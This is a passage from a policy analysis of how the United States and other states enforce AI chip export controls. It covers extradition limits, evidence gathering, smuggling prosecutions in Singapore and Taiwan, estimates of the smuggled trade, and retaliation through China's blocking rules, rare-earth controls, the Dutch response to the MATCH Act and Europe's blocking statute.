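Prosecutors have apparently not charged any of the six companies over distillation. Alibaba would be the most vulnerable to a charge because it has American offices and data centres and its shares trade in New York. Most of the others could probably ignore a charge, as a company without American subsidiaries could ignore a summons over stolen documents.

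Sanctions and export controls are therefore the more likely response, though the measures Washington took in the autumn concerned other matters. The October sanctions were about Google's files, and in November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List because of chips. Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act would still depend on whether distillation is theft of a trade secret, but officials would decide that instead of a jury. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List without accusing it of theft, so the question does not arise there. It listed Z.AI, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025, well before the agencies accused the company of distillation. But a listed company can still query an American model through someone else's account.

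## Arrests, evidence and how much smuggling is stopped

A Chinese laboratory or chip broker can ignore American charges as long as the people who run it stay in China. The 12 defendants who have appeared in the four main chip cases all surrendered or were arrested in the United States. To reach anyone else, prosecutors need another government to make the arrest and often to help collect the evidence.

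### Getting a defendant to the United States

When a grand jury indicts someone abroad, the U.S. arrest warrant has no force there. Prosecutors can ask Interpol to circulate a red notice, which alerts police around the world, but many countries will not arrest a person on a notice alone. The United States usually has to request extradition under a treaty. Local police make the arrest, a local judge checks the request against the treaty, and in most countries a minister makes the final decision. In urgent cases, American officials can ask for the arrest first and send the full papers later, as they did with Meng Wanzhou in Canada.

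The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, including four of the five that BIS singled out in November 2026 for their risk of diversion. It has none with the fifth, Indonesia, or with China or Taiwan, and it suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020 after Beijing imposed a national security law there.

Export charges are hard to use under these treaties because of dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Suppose American prosecutors sought to extradite the Kuala Lumpur dealer who resold a server to Shenzhen without an American licence. Until July 2025 he could argue that such a sale was not a crime in Malaysia. Since then Malaysia has required its own permit for exporting American AI chips, so that argument is much weaker for recent sales. Singapore's 1931 treaty with the United States lists the crimes it covers, which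 include obtaining goods by false pretences but not breaking export controls.

Fraud charges largely avoid this problem, but prosecutors have to choose their charges carefully at the start, because a country that extradites someone for fraud normally does so on condition that the United States tries the person only for that offense. According to the Congressional Research Service, more recent treaties deal with some of the older obstacles, including strict dual criminality rules and reluctance to extradite for conduct outside the requesting country.

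Many countries also refuse to surrender their own citizens. China's extradition law forbids it, and Taiwan's does too, with narrow exceptions. Ruei-Tsang Chang, the fugitive manager in the Manhattan server case, is a Taiwanese national, according to the think tank FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). He is probably safe from extradition as long as he stays in Taiwan, although he could be tried there.

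Such people usually end up in an American court because they travel abroad. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer trying to obtain General Electric's jet engine technology, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet a GE engineer. Belgium arrested and extradited him, and an American judge later sentenced him to 20 years. He went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. In a drug case, police in Guatemala arrested a Chinese citizen in July 2025 at American request, and Guatemala handed him over the following January, according to the Justice Department. The lack of an extradition treaty with China protects Chinese citizens only while they are in China or another country that won't hand them over to the United States.

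No country appears to have extradited anyone to the United States over AI chips. The cases are recent, and extradition can take years when the defendant fights it, so this may change.

### What happens to a defendant who stays away

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Crosby v. United States* (1993) that an American court cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant, so the case stays pending. The indictment also keeps the deadline for bringing charges from running out, so Chang could face the same counts if he landed in New York in 2040.

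A defendant who stays abroad has to consider the risk of arrest each time he crosses a border. Prosecutors may keep an indictment secret until the defendant travels, so a broker who has heard nothing from the American authorities cannot be sure he has not been charged. Banks outside China screen their customers for criminal charges and often drop those who have been charged, even though an indictment alone does not oblige them to. A supplier that sells American technology to a man under indictment for smuggling will struggle to claim later that it had no idea where the technology might go. The Commerce Department can also suspend his right to receive American exports before any conviction. If he owns property in the United States, a judge can refuse to let him contest its confiscation while he avoids the criminal case.

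All of this hurts an executive with a house in Vancouver or a supplier in Taipei far more than it hurts a broker who lives and banks in Shenzhen and sells to Chinese customers.

### Serving a company and finding the evidence

When the defendant is a foreign company, prosecutors serve a summons instead of making an arrest. Until 2016 they had to mail a copy to an American address, and that requirement held up the case against China's Pangang Group. Now they can use any method that gives the company notice, and the Ninth Circuit accepted in 2018 that handing the papers to Pangang's American lawyers was enough.

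The official way to get evidence from abroad is through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect documents or question witnesses. The United States has such agreements with China and Taiwan. The agreement with China has produced few bank records, and since 2018 Chinese law has forbidden anyone in the country to give evidence to foreign prosecutors without official approval. The Congressional Research Service notes that a defendant's Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses also limits the use of depositions taken abroad.

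American prosecutors can demand financial records from Chinese banks without going through Chinese officials. In 2019, while investigating a Hong Kong front company suspected of moving more than $100 million for North Korea, they demanded its records from three Chinese banks. Two of the banks had branches in the United States and received ordinary grand jury subpoenas. The third had only correspondent accounts there, so its subpoena came under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which lets the government demand records from foreign banks that hold such accounts.

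All three banks refused, arguing that Chinese law forbade them to comply and that the Americans should use the legal assistance agreement instead. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected both arguments in July 2019 and upheld fines of $50,000 a day for each bank. It found that two of the banks had accepted the authority of American courts when they opened branches in the United States, and that the third bank's use of its correspondent accounts was a sufficient link to the country. The judges accepted that the banks might face penalties in China but gave more weight to the American interest in the investigation.

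Congress then widened the power, and since January 2021 a subpoena to a foreign bank with a correspondent account can cover any account at the bank, wherever it keeps the records. If the foreign bank defies the subpoena, the government can order American banks to close the correspondent account within ten business days.

In a chip case, if a buyer in Shenzhen pays a Malaysian dealer in renminbi, prosecutors can still demand the records of his renminbi account as long as his bank also clears dollars in New York. They might not use this power often, because cutting off a large Chinese bank would cause a diplomatic crisis, and the bank's managers presumably know that.

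BIS can ask to inspect a server after delivery, which it calls a post-shipment verification, but it has no police powers abroad and needs consent. According to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), BIS officials in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. They visited Megaspeed on 24 June, with its then chief executive, Alice Huang, present.

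Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed from that visit, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). American officials had been investigating the company since 2024, and Singapore's police since February 2025. For about four months, both governments were investigating the same company over the same kind of servers, and Singapore did not know about the American investigation.

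### Singapore: fraud, with no mention of a licence

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie in Singapore to get around them. Its police opened their inquiry after an anonymous tip and charged three men on 27 February 2025. The main defendant is Alan Wei, who was chief executive of three related companies known as the Aperia Group.

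The accusation closely resembles the wire fraud example of a false certificate. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei and two colleagues allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that the servers went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. A separate defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out.

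In July 2026 prosecutors added charges against all of them and against four companies. Wei now faces 11 counts of fraud and money laundering. He allegedly spent more than S$38 million (about US$29 million) of the proceeds on a house worth S$55 million, which he may not sell while the case continues. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that his lawyers said he and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge, and asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux". American chip rules did change several times in those years. That would be a reasonable answer to a charge of breaking the rules, but it does not explain why anyone would misstate the end user.

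The newest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, helped to run two companies that bought servers from Aperia. On 13 November prosecutors charged him with 41 counts, one for each purchase. The purchases came to 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that Aperia had obtained the servers by fraud, which would make buying them a laundering offence. Under this theory, prosecutors can charge buyers further down the chain who never spoke to an American supplier. American prosecutors brought laundering charges over the money in the Tampa case, but they have not tried anything quite like this for the hardware.

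The Megaspeed case shows how the same approach can fail for lack of evidence. Singapore's police suspected that the company's servers had left Malaysia, contrary to what it had declared, but they needed records from other countries to prove it. The ministry says police asked the US Justice Department and the FBI several times for help getting information from Super Micro, and received little. American investigators may have been protecting their own case, since US prosecutors charged the Super Micro co-founder in March 2026. The United States often complains that other countries do too little about smuggling, but here it had records that Singapore says it needed.

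In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it had too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations, though police found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Police held her passport for eight months (CBS News, *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months*, 2026), then gave it back with a stern warning and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Taiwan has barred her too (Stan, *Alice Huang barred from Singapore and Taiwan after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began, and the United States has the same trouble with absent suspects.

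### Malaysia's permits and Taiwan's prosecutions

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Exporters have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse the chips.

The rule gives Malaysian officials a domestic offence to charge, which they had largely lacked. It covers only chips that leave or pass through the country, so it does not stop a Malaysian data centre from renting its chips to a Chinese customer, or one local company from selling servers to another. The US government evidently found it insufficient, because Malaysia was among the five countries that BIS made subject to American licences in November 2026.

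On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over the alleged illegal export to China of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the number as eight. The defendants include an Nvidia manager who allegedly authorised the release of the chips, and two people from Super Micro, which says the arrests resulted from its cooperation with the authorities.

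The prosecutors said that 50 of the 130 servers reached China through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants.

Taiwan reserves its harshest penalties for theft of chipmaking technology. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of the most advanced production process at TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's chips, and asked for sentences of up to 14 years.

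| Country | Main accusation | People charged | Goods | Longest term per count | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (four main cases) | Conspiracy, unlicensed export, smuggling | 14 | $2.5 billion of servers in the largest case | 20 years | Two guilty pleas, two fugitives |
| Singapore | Lying to suppliers, laundering | 5, plus six companies | 917 servers in the newest charges | 20 years for fraud, 10 for laundering | Cases pending in November 2026 |
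| Taiwan (server case) | Illegal export | 9, by AP's count | 130 servers | 5 years | Charges in August 2026 |

Asian prosecutors can try people whom American prosecutors mostly cannot. Wei and his colleagues live in Singapore, and the Nvidia manager was arrested in Taiwan. The local charges may also permanently prevent their extradition to the United States, because extradition treaties commonly bar the surrender of someone already on trial for the same crime at home. Washington probably still benefits, because a five-year sentence in Taiwan is more useful to it than an American maximum of 20 years that nobody will serve.

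### The budget and what it buys

The federal government spent $122 million on policing export controls in 2025. In CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham, an analyst at FDD, compared that figure with the $2.5 billion in the Manhattan case. The comparison is a little unfair to the enforcers, since the value of a cargo doesn't determine what it costs to catch. It also overstates the money available to police chip smuggling, because the $122 million has to cover every controlled product and every destination, including machine tools for Russia and drone parts for Iran.

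FDD's earlier brief mentions reported staff shortages at BIS. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, thinks the main reason smuggling continues is that enforcers cannot track AI chips at scale.

More money would presumably help, and enforcement can bring in more than it costs. Seagate's $300 million settlement alone was well over twice the 2025 budget. Burnham also wants Congress to require closer checks on customers before a sale, because American law does little to stop a Chinese company from buying chips inside the United States. Those checks would have helped against Alan Hsu, who allegedly needed only a shell company and a false end user. Their value is less clear in the Manhattan case, where the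 manufacturer did audit the buyer.

A bigger budget would not have solved every problem with the Megaspeed inquiry. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that Commerce paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the Entity List decision then stalled for months.

Even in the cases that agents uncovered, much of the hardware got through. Agents in the Houston investigation seized more than $50 million worth of chips, according to the Justice Department, out of at least $160 million worth that the network exported or tried to export. Taiwan stopped 56 of 130 servers. Enforcers almost certainly stop a smaller share of the whole trade, because these figures cover only schemes that somebody noticed.

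### Estimates of the whole trade

A commonly cited 2025 study from the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the study relied largely on press investigations and other public evidence.

Later figures are higher, though they measure different things. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the equivalent of several hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range that extends past a million.

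The Manhattan indictment can be used as a rough check on these estimates. If an eight-chip server costs about $400,000, the $510 million worth that allegedly reached China comes to about 1,275 servers, or 10,000 chips. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. The price is an assumption, and prosecutors do not say that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. Still, the servers that one scheme allegedly sent there in three weeks of spring 2025 were worth half the newspaper's minimum estimate for the entire quarter, which makes the low end of the 2025 study's range look implausible for later years.

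David Feith, in an assessment for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, compared with about 6.89 million from the American side. An H100 does less than half the work of Nvidia's newer chips, so 140,000 smuggled H100s equal perhaps 60,000 of the newer ones at most. That would still be a large addition to what Huawei can make.

Anyone making these estimates has to infer the undetected trade from the part that was discovered. They also have to guess prices, avoid counting the same servers twice as they pass between brokers, and decide whether to count chips in Malaysia that legally serve Chinese customers. Changing any of these choices can change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

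### What stricter enforcement might change

Rhodium instead projects the ratio between all the AI computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. It compares this ratio under two American policies.

Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but through the big American cloud companies. The American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. Under robust enforcement, the United States closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China. This doubles the lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12. What happens by 2030 depends heavily on how fast China can expand its own chip production:

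| American lead in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total stays the same, doubling the ratio in 2027 halves the computing power that Chinese companies can use. Rhodium's figures therefore imply that smuggled chips, rented chips and licensed H200s together would otherwise supply about half of that power. That share explains why Rhodium Group treats closing the back doors as necessary under either policy.

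The best argument against strict enforcement, long made by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others, is that tighter controls would push China to build its own chips faster. If they are right, the choice of row in the table would also change the column, so the United States would be choosing between the top left and the bottom right. The lead in 2030 would be 5 times either way. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a much bigger lead in 2027, which matters a great deal to people who think the next few years will decide the contest and little to those who expect a long one. Others argue that Beijing is already pushing self-reliance as hard as it can, so American restraint would gain nothing.

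Rhodium itself expects a muddle between the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and presidential advisers rise and fall.

None of these figures isolates the effect of prosecutions. Rhodium's enforcement scenario combines smuggling cases with the November data centre rule and a decision on licences, neither of which requires arrests. The smuggling estimates describe how much got through, and nobody knows how much more would have without the indictments. The limited evidence suggests that smugglers adapt. After agents intercepted Hsu's first batch in Atlanta, the network moved to warehouses around New York. The servers in the Taiwan case went through Indonesia and Japan, which had barely appeared in the earlier American cases.

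The price of smuggled chips may be a better measure of deterrence than the number of arrests. If prosecutions deter enough brokers, those who remain should charge more for the risk. In mid-2025 the *Financial Times* found servers with B200 chips selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States. A buyer with a data centre to fill could afford that premium, and it gave brokers a handsome return at a time when American prosecutors had not yet won a conviction for chip smuggling.

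## How other states object and retaliate

American prosecutors rely on other governments for arrests and records, but many of those governments dispute part of the law behind the requests. States generally accept that the United States may decide what leaves its territory and on what terms, but they object when it claims control over goods that a foreign buyer already owns, goods made abroad with American tools, or payments that only pass through New York.

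### Do goods have a nationality?

The classic statement of the objection dates from 1982. In June of that year, President Reagan tried to slow the building of a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by forbidding foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms using American technology under licence, to supply equipment for it. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, replied that a state may regulate its territory and its nationals, and that goods and technology have no nationality.

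That September a Dutch court ordered Sensor, a company in the Netherlands with a Texan parent, to deliver an order of geophones to a French customer. Sensor had refused because the customer meant to send the devices, which detect vibrations underground, to the Soviet Union in breach of the American embargo. The court rejected nationality, effects and the protection of the state as grounds for applying the embargo to Sensor. The United States dropped the pipeline controls in November.

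The United States usually responds to such objections that the buyer agreed to the restriction by signing an end-user certificate or accepting a technology licence that requires compliance with US export law. Other countries also rely on consent. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, because Germany had promised not to re-export it.

Consent is a good justification for applying American rules to the Kuala Lumpur reseller who signed a certificate for a company in San Jose, but not to a later buyer who promised nothing to anyone in America. It is also a weak justification for restricting a foundry that bought American tools years before 2020 and then learned that it could no longer make chips for Huawei. The European Community raised a related objection in 1982, when it complained that Washington was using clauses in private contracts to get around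 the limits on its jurisdiction.

Washington also argues that chips in Chinese hands threaten American security, which would justify its rules under the effects and protection principles. This argument is strongest for chips bound for a weapons laboratory. It is weaker for chips bound for an ordinary commercial data centre, because the harm is distant and depends on what other people do later. In the classic effects cases, cartels directly raised prices for American buyers.

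Scholars are similarly divided. The international lawyers Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert argued in 2020 that many secondary sanctions lack a valid basis in jurisdiction, and they doubted that a correspondent account in New York is enough to establish one. William Dodge takes much the same view of dollar clearing. By contrast, Jeffrey Meyer, a law professor who later became a federal judge, argued in 2009 that a state may forbid its own people to deal with certain parties, even if the purpose is to change how foreigners behave.

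Meyer's argument covers much of American practice. It would let Washington bar American suppliers from selling to Megaspeed, the Singapore company on the Entity List, and bar American banks from holding accounts for a foreign bank. But it does not cover the Entity List's further requirement that a Malaysian dealer refuse to sell Megaspeed a server he already owns.

### Beijing's answer to the November rule

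China objects to nearly all of this enforcement. The US Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, and two Chinese ministries responded the next day. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said it interfered with normal trade between China and other countries and went against understandings reached by the US and Chinese governments.

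*China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the curbs, and also asked for talks. President Xi was due to host President Trump at a summit in Shenzhen within days.

On 24 November, the day after Megaspeed went on the Entity List, China's commerce ministry announced that it would extend the suspension of its curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. The ministry had all but banned these exports in December 2024, a day after an earlier round of American chip controls, and had suspended the ban during the 2025 trade truce. The metals have uses in chips and weapons. Beijing had threatened retaliation over the November rule, but a week later it was still keeping its side of the truce.

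### China's legal tools

China had few laws for this kind of dispute before 2020. It now has several that overlap:

| Tool | Date | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | September 2020 | Trade, investment and entry bans on foreign companies that cut off or harm Chinese ones | TechInsights, October 2025 |
| Blocking Rules | January 2021 | An order forbidding people in China to comply with a foreign measure | Refinery order, May 2026 |
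| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | Asset freezes, entry bans, and lawsuits against those who carry out foreign sanctions | Haiyue's suits, 2026 |
| Regulations under that law | March 2025 | More detail on what officials can freeze, including shares and intellectual property | – |
| Regulations on improper extraterritorial jurisdiction | April 2026 | Action against any foreign measure that officials find improper, with a "Malicious Entity List" | Nuctech decision, May 2026 |

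The TechInsights listing is the most closely tied to chip enforcement. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them, had just reported finding foreign components in Huawei's AI processors. Such reports help American officials decide which suppliers to investigate.

The 2021 rules are a blocking statute, a law that forbids people in one state to comply with another state's extraterritorial rules. They cover foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* explains the procedure. A company that runs into such a measure has 30 days to report it to the commerce ministry. If officials from several departments find the measure unjustified, the ministry can order people not to recognise, enforce or observe it. Anyone who loses money because someone else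 obeyed the foreign measure can sue in a Chinese court.

The April 2026 regulations are broader. According to Reed Smith, officials must consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an "appropriate nexus" with the state claiming jurisdiction, and whether the measure harms China's interests. They may also consider any other factor they think relevant. American courts also require a nexus, but in China the officials who want to retaliate decide whether one exists. People who help carry out an improper measure risk being put on the Malicious Entity List, which can lead to frozen assets, fines, deportation and a ban on trade with China.

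### A bank in Shanghai with two masters

China issued its first order under the 2021 rules on 2 May 2026. The order covers Hengli Petrochemical, which runs a refinery in Dalian with a capacity of about 400,000 barrels a day, and four smaller refiners under the same US sanctions. The US Treasury had blocked Hengli eight days earlier for allegedly buying Iranian oil. Hengli denies any trade with Iran.

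The Chinese order binds everyone in China, including the local subsidiaries of foreign companies, as Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains. Suppose an American bank's subsidiary in Shanghai holds an account for Hengli. The Iran sanctions cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies, so the bank must freeze the account or face penalties in the United States. If it freezes the account, it breaks the Chinese order, and Hengli can sue for the loss.

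The subsidiary can ask the Chinese ministry for an exemption, which should normally take no more than 30 days, or, as Squire Patton Boggs suggests, ask the US Treasury for a licence. It could also cite an ordinary commercial reason for closing the account, and Hengli would then have difficulty proving the real reason.

The order probably did little to calm Hengli's customers. Within about a week of the American sanctions, and before Beijing acted, Hengli's parent group cut the refiner's stake in the group's Singapore trading company from 100% to 5%. Some traders doubted that even this would reassure the people they dealt with. Fortune reported that banks can avoid some of the risk by settling in yuan, since those payments are harder for American officials to see.

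China's first decision under the April regulations concerned an EU investigation into whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received unfair subsidies. European officials had reportedly demanded extensive records from Chinese banks. On 15 May China's justice ministry declared this an improper use of jurisdiction and forbade anyone to assist. American investigators in chip cases also want Chinese bank records. China could issue a similar decision against an American subpoena, and a bank that complied would then risk much more than a breach of the general 2018 ban.

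Private lawsuits have begun too. In July 2023 Haiyue Energy, a company under Chinese state control, sent about $40 million through two American correspondent banks to pay a Hong Kong oil dealer, but the banks never completed the transfers. Seven months later the Treasury blocked the dealer as an alleged front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the banks told Haiyue that the money had been frozen or handed to the Treasury. Haiyue itself was not under sanctions. It sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai in early 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*, and both cases are pending.

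If Haiyue wins, a subsidiary in Shanghai will have to pay because its parent or a sister company obeyed American law in New York. That ruling would itself have a fairly broad extraterritorial effect.

None of these measures has yet targeted American chip rules, though the November rule would fit the Blocking Rules quite well because it restricts dealings between Chinese companies and data centres in third countries. Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to a Chinese customer, about three times the American threshold, and decides to end the contract before the February 2027 deadline. If Beijing had blocked the rule, the customer could sue the company's sales office in Shanghai, and the company might lose that office. But if the company kept the customer without an American licence, it could lose its supply of Nvidia chips and, as a result, its whole business.

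Most data centre operators outside China would therefore obey US rules. A Chinese blocking order has force only over people and companies with interests in China, and it cannot make Nvidia sell chips. To put real pressure on the United States, China needed to control the supply of something that the United States and its allies could not easily buy elsewhere.

### China's own foreign direct product rule

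China used rare earths as leverage. These metals go into strong magnets and some chipmaking materials, and China dominates their refining. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry published *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, which required foreign companies to get a Chinese permit before sending certain goods from one foreign country to another.

Jones Day (2025) called parts of the notice the Chinese version of the American minimum-content and foreign direct product rules. The notice covered foreign-made magnets, components containing those magnets, and the metal targets that manufacturers use to coat chips, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The usual American minimum is 25%. Under the Chinese rule, a German company would need Beijing's permission to sell a €1,000 electric motor to a Dutch one if the motor contained €1 worth of Chinese dysprosium, a rare earth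 used in magnets.

The notice also covered magnets and targets made abroad with Chinese refining or magnet-making technology. In principle it barred sales to foreign militaries, and to companies at least half owned by a party on China's control lists. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making the most advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the circuits on those chips, was preparing for the effects, Geopolitechs reported.

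China had already adopted the simpler American technique of controlling goods after they leave the country. Its 2024 ban on gallium and germanium made people in any country liable if they passed those Chinese metals on to the United States. In June 2026 the ministry added ten American companies, including the rare earth producer MP Materials, to its export control list and barred institutions and individuals everywhere from supplying them with Chinese dual-use goods (Tao and Qi, 2026, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*).

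International law lets an injured state respond with otherwise unlawful measures, but only against the state that injured it. A Chinese permit requirement for trade between Germany and the Netherlands does not meet that condition, even if Beijing defends it as reciprocity. China can still argue that American rules reach too far, but its October 2025 controls make it harder to argue that a state may never control foreign-made goods because of what went into them.

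### The 50% rule as a bargaining chip

The rare earth rule came ten days after BIS extended the Entity List restrictions, on 29 September 2025, to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Before that, listed companies could often keep buying through subsidiaries that BIS had not listed. Lawyers call the American rule the 50% rule or the affiliates rule.

One of the companies it threatened was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers to block Nexperia's decisions, citing an alleged improper transfer of production to a company owned by Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had said in June that the chief executive would have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption.

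A BIS rule meant to stop evasion had helped start a dispute between China and the Netherlands. China then barred Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting, and European carmakers worried about running out of parts. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive and took control of most of Wingtech's votes. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its executives in a Chinese court for about $1.2 billion under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

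After the rare earth announcement, President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. In November, China suspended its new rare earth rules and BIS suspended the affiliates rule, each for a year.

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but each government has extended its own to 10 January 2027. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) describes the Chinese extension as part of a wider pause while the two sides negotiate a longer trade deal. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (DIGITIMES, 2026) places the American extension in the same truce.

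BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the delay. It cites a statute that authorises controls on foreign parties who threaten national security, yet suspends the control for two more months. The identical end dates make it fairly obvious that Washington is trading the control for a secure supply of magnets. Weapons need magnets, and governments do trade security measures for other security benefits. But a foreign court weighing whether an American rule truly protects national security would notice that Washington had been willing to negotiate over one.

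### Allies and the MATCH Act

Unlike China, the Netherlands shares much of Washington's aim. It already restricts ASML's sales of advanced machines to China. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools in 2024, it exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan because both countries had controls of their own.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would put pressure on that arrangement. It would push allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and direct the Commerce Department to impose restrictions itself if they did not. According to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), the bill is expected to cover the sale and servicing of immersion deep ultraviolet machines. These are an older generation than ASML's best, but Chinese factories can make fairly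 advanced chips with them. Servicing matters because machines that print features a few dozen nanometres wide soon become useless without maintenance.

The United States would have leverage because ASML's San Diego subsidiary makes light sources for the company's machines. Washington could rely partly on controlling those American parts and would not need to claim that a Dutch machine is American.

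The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 18 November in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. He said that if it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

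The Dutch parliament then wrote to American lawmakers that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and announced his own appeal to Congress. In the week of 7 December, Sjoerdsma left for Washington to lobby in person. On 8 December, Chu's *Dutch lobbying against MATCH Act shows pushback on US long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal, and a vote was approaching.

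Chinese state media have covered this with some enthusiasm, and several of the Dutch statements reached English readers through them. Unlike China's complaint, the Dutch one is about who decides on Dutch exports. The Netherlands might well restrict some of these machines voluntarily, as it has before. Supporters of the bill could reply that Chinese factories have plenty of ASML equipment despite years of persuasion. That is a fair point about results, but it does not give Congress authority over a Dutch company.

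### Europe's blocking statute

In 1996 the EU adopted a blocking statute against the Helms-Burton Act and other American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It updated the statute in 2018, when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. The Chinese rules are partly modeled on the EU statute. Both ban compliance with the foreign laws they target, allow exemptions and provide a right to sue.

The EU statute applies only to the American laws named in its annex, which concern Cuba and Iran and do not include export controls on chips. The Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act, but the statute's record suggests this would have little effect.

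Its best-known test came when Telekom Deutschland, a German phone company, cut off the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank that the United States had put back under sanctions in November 2018. The bank depended on the lines to do business. Telekom gave no reason, and its parent, Deutsche Telekom, made about half its revenue in the United States.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021) that the EU blocking statute's ban on complying with certain American sanctions applies even when no American authority has ordered a company to comply. A company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying those sanctions, it has to prove it had another reason. A court can cancel a termination that breaks the statute.

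The Court then softened the rule by requiring judges also to consider whether cancelling the termination would be disproportionate, given the losses the company would risk in the United States and whether it had applied for an exemption. A company with a large American business and a small Iranian customer therefore has a decent defence, and such companies are the most likely to cut off the customer.

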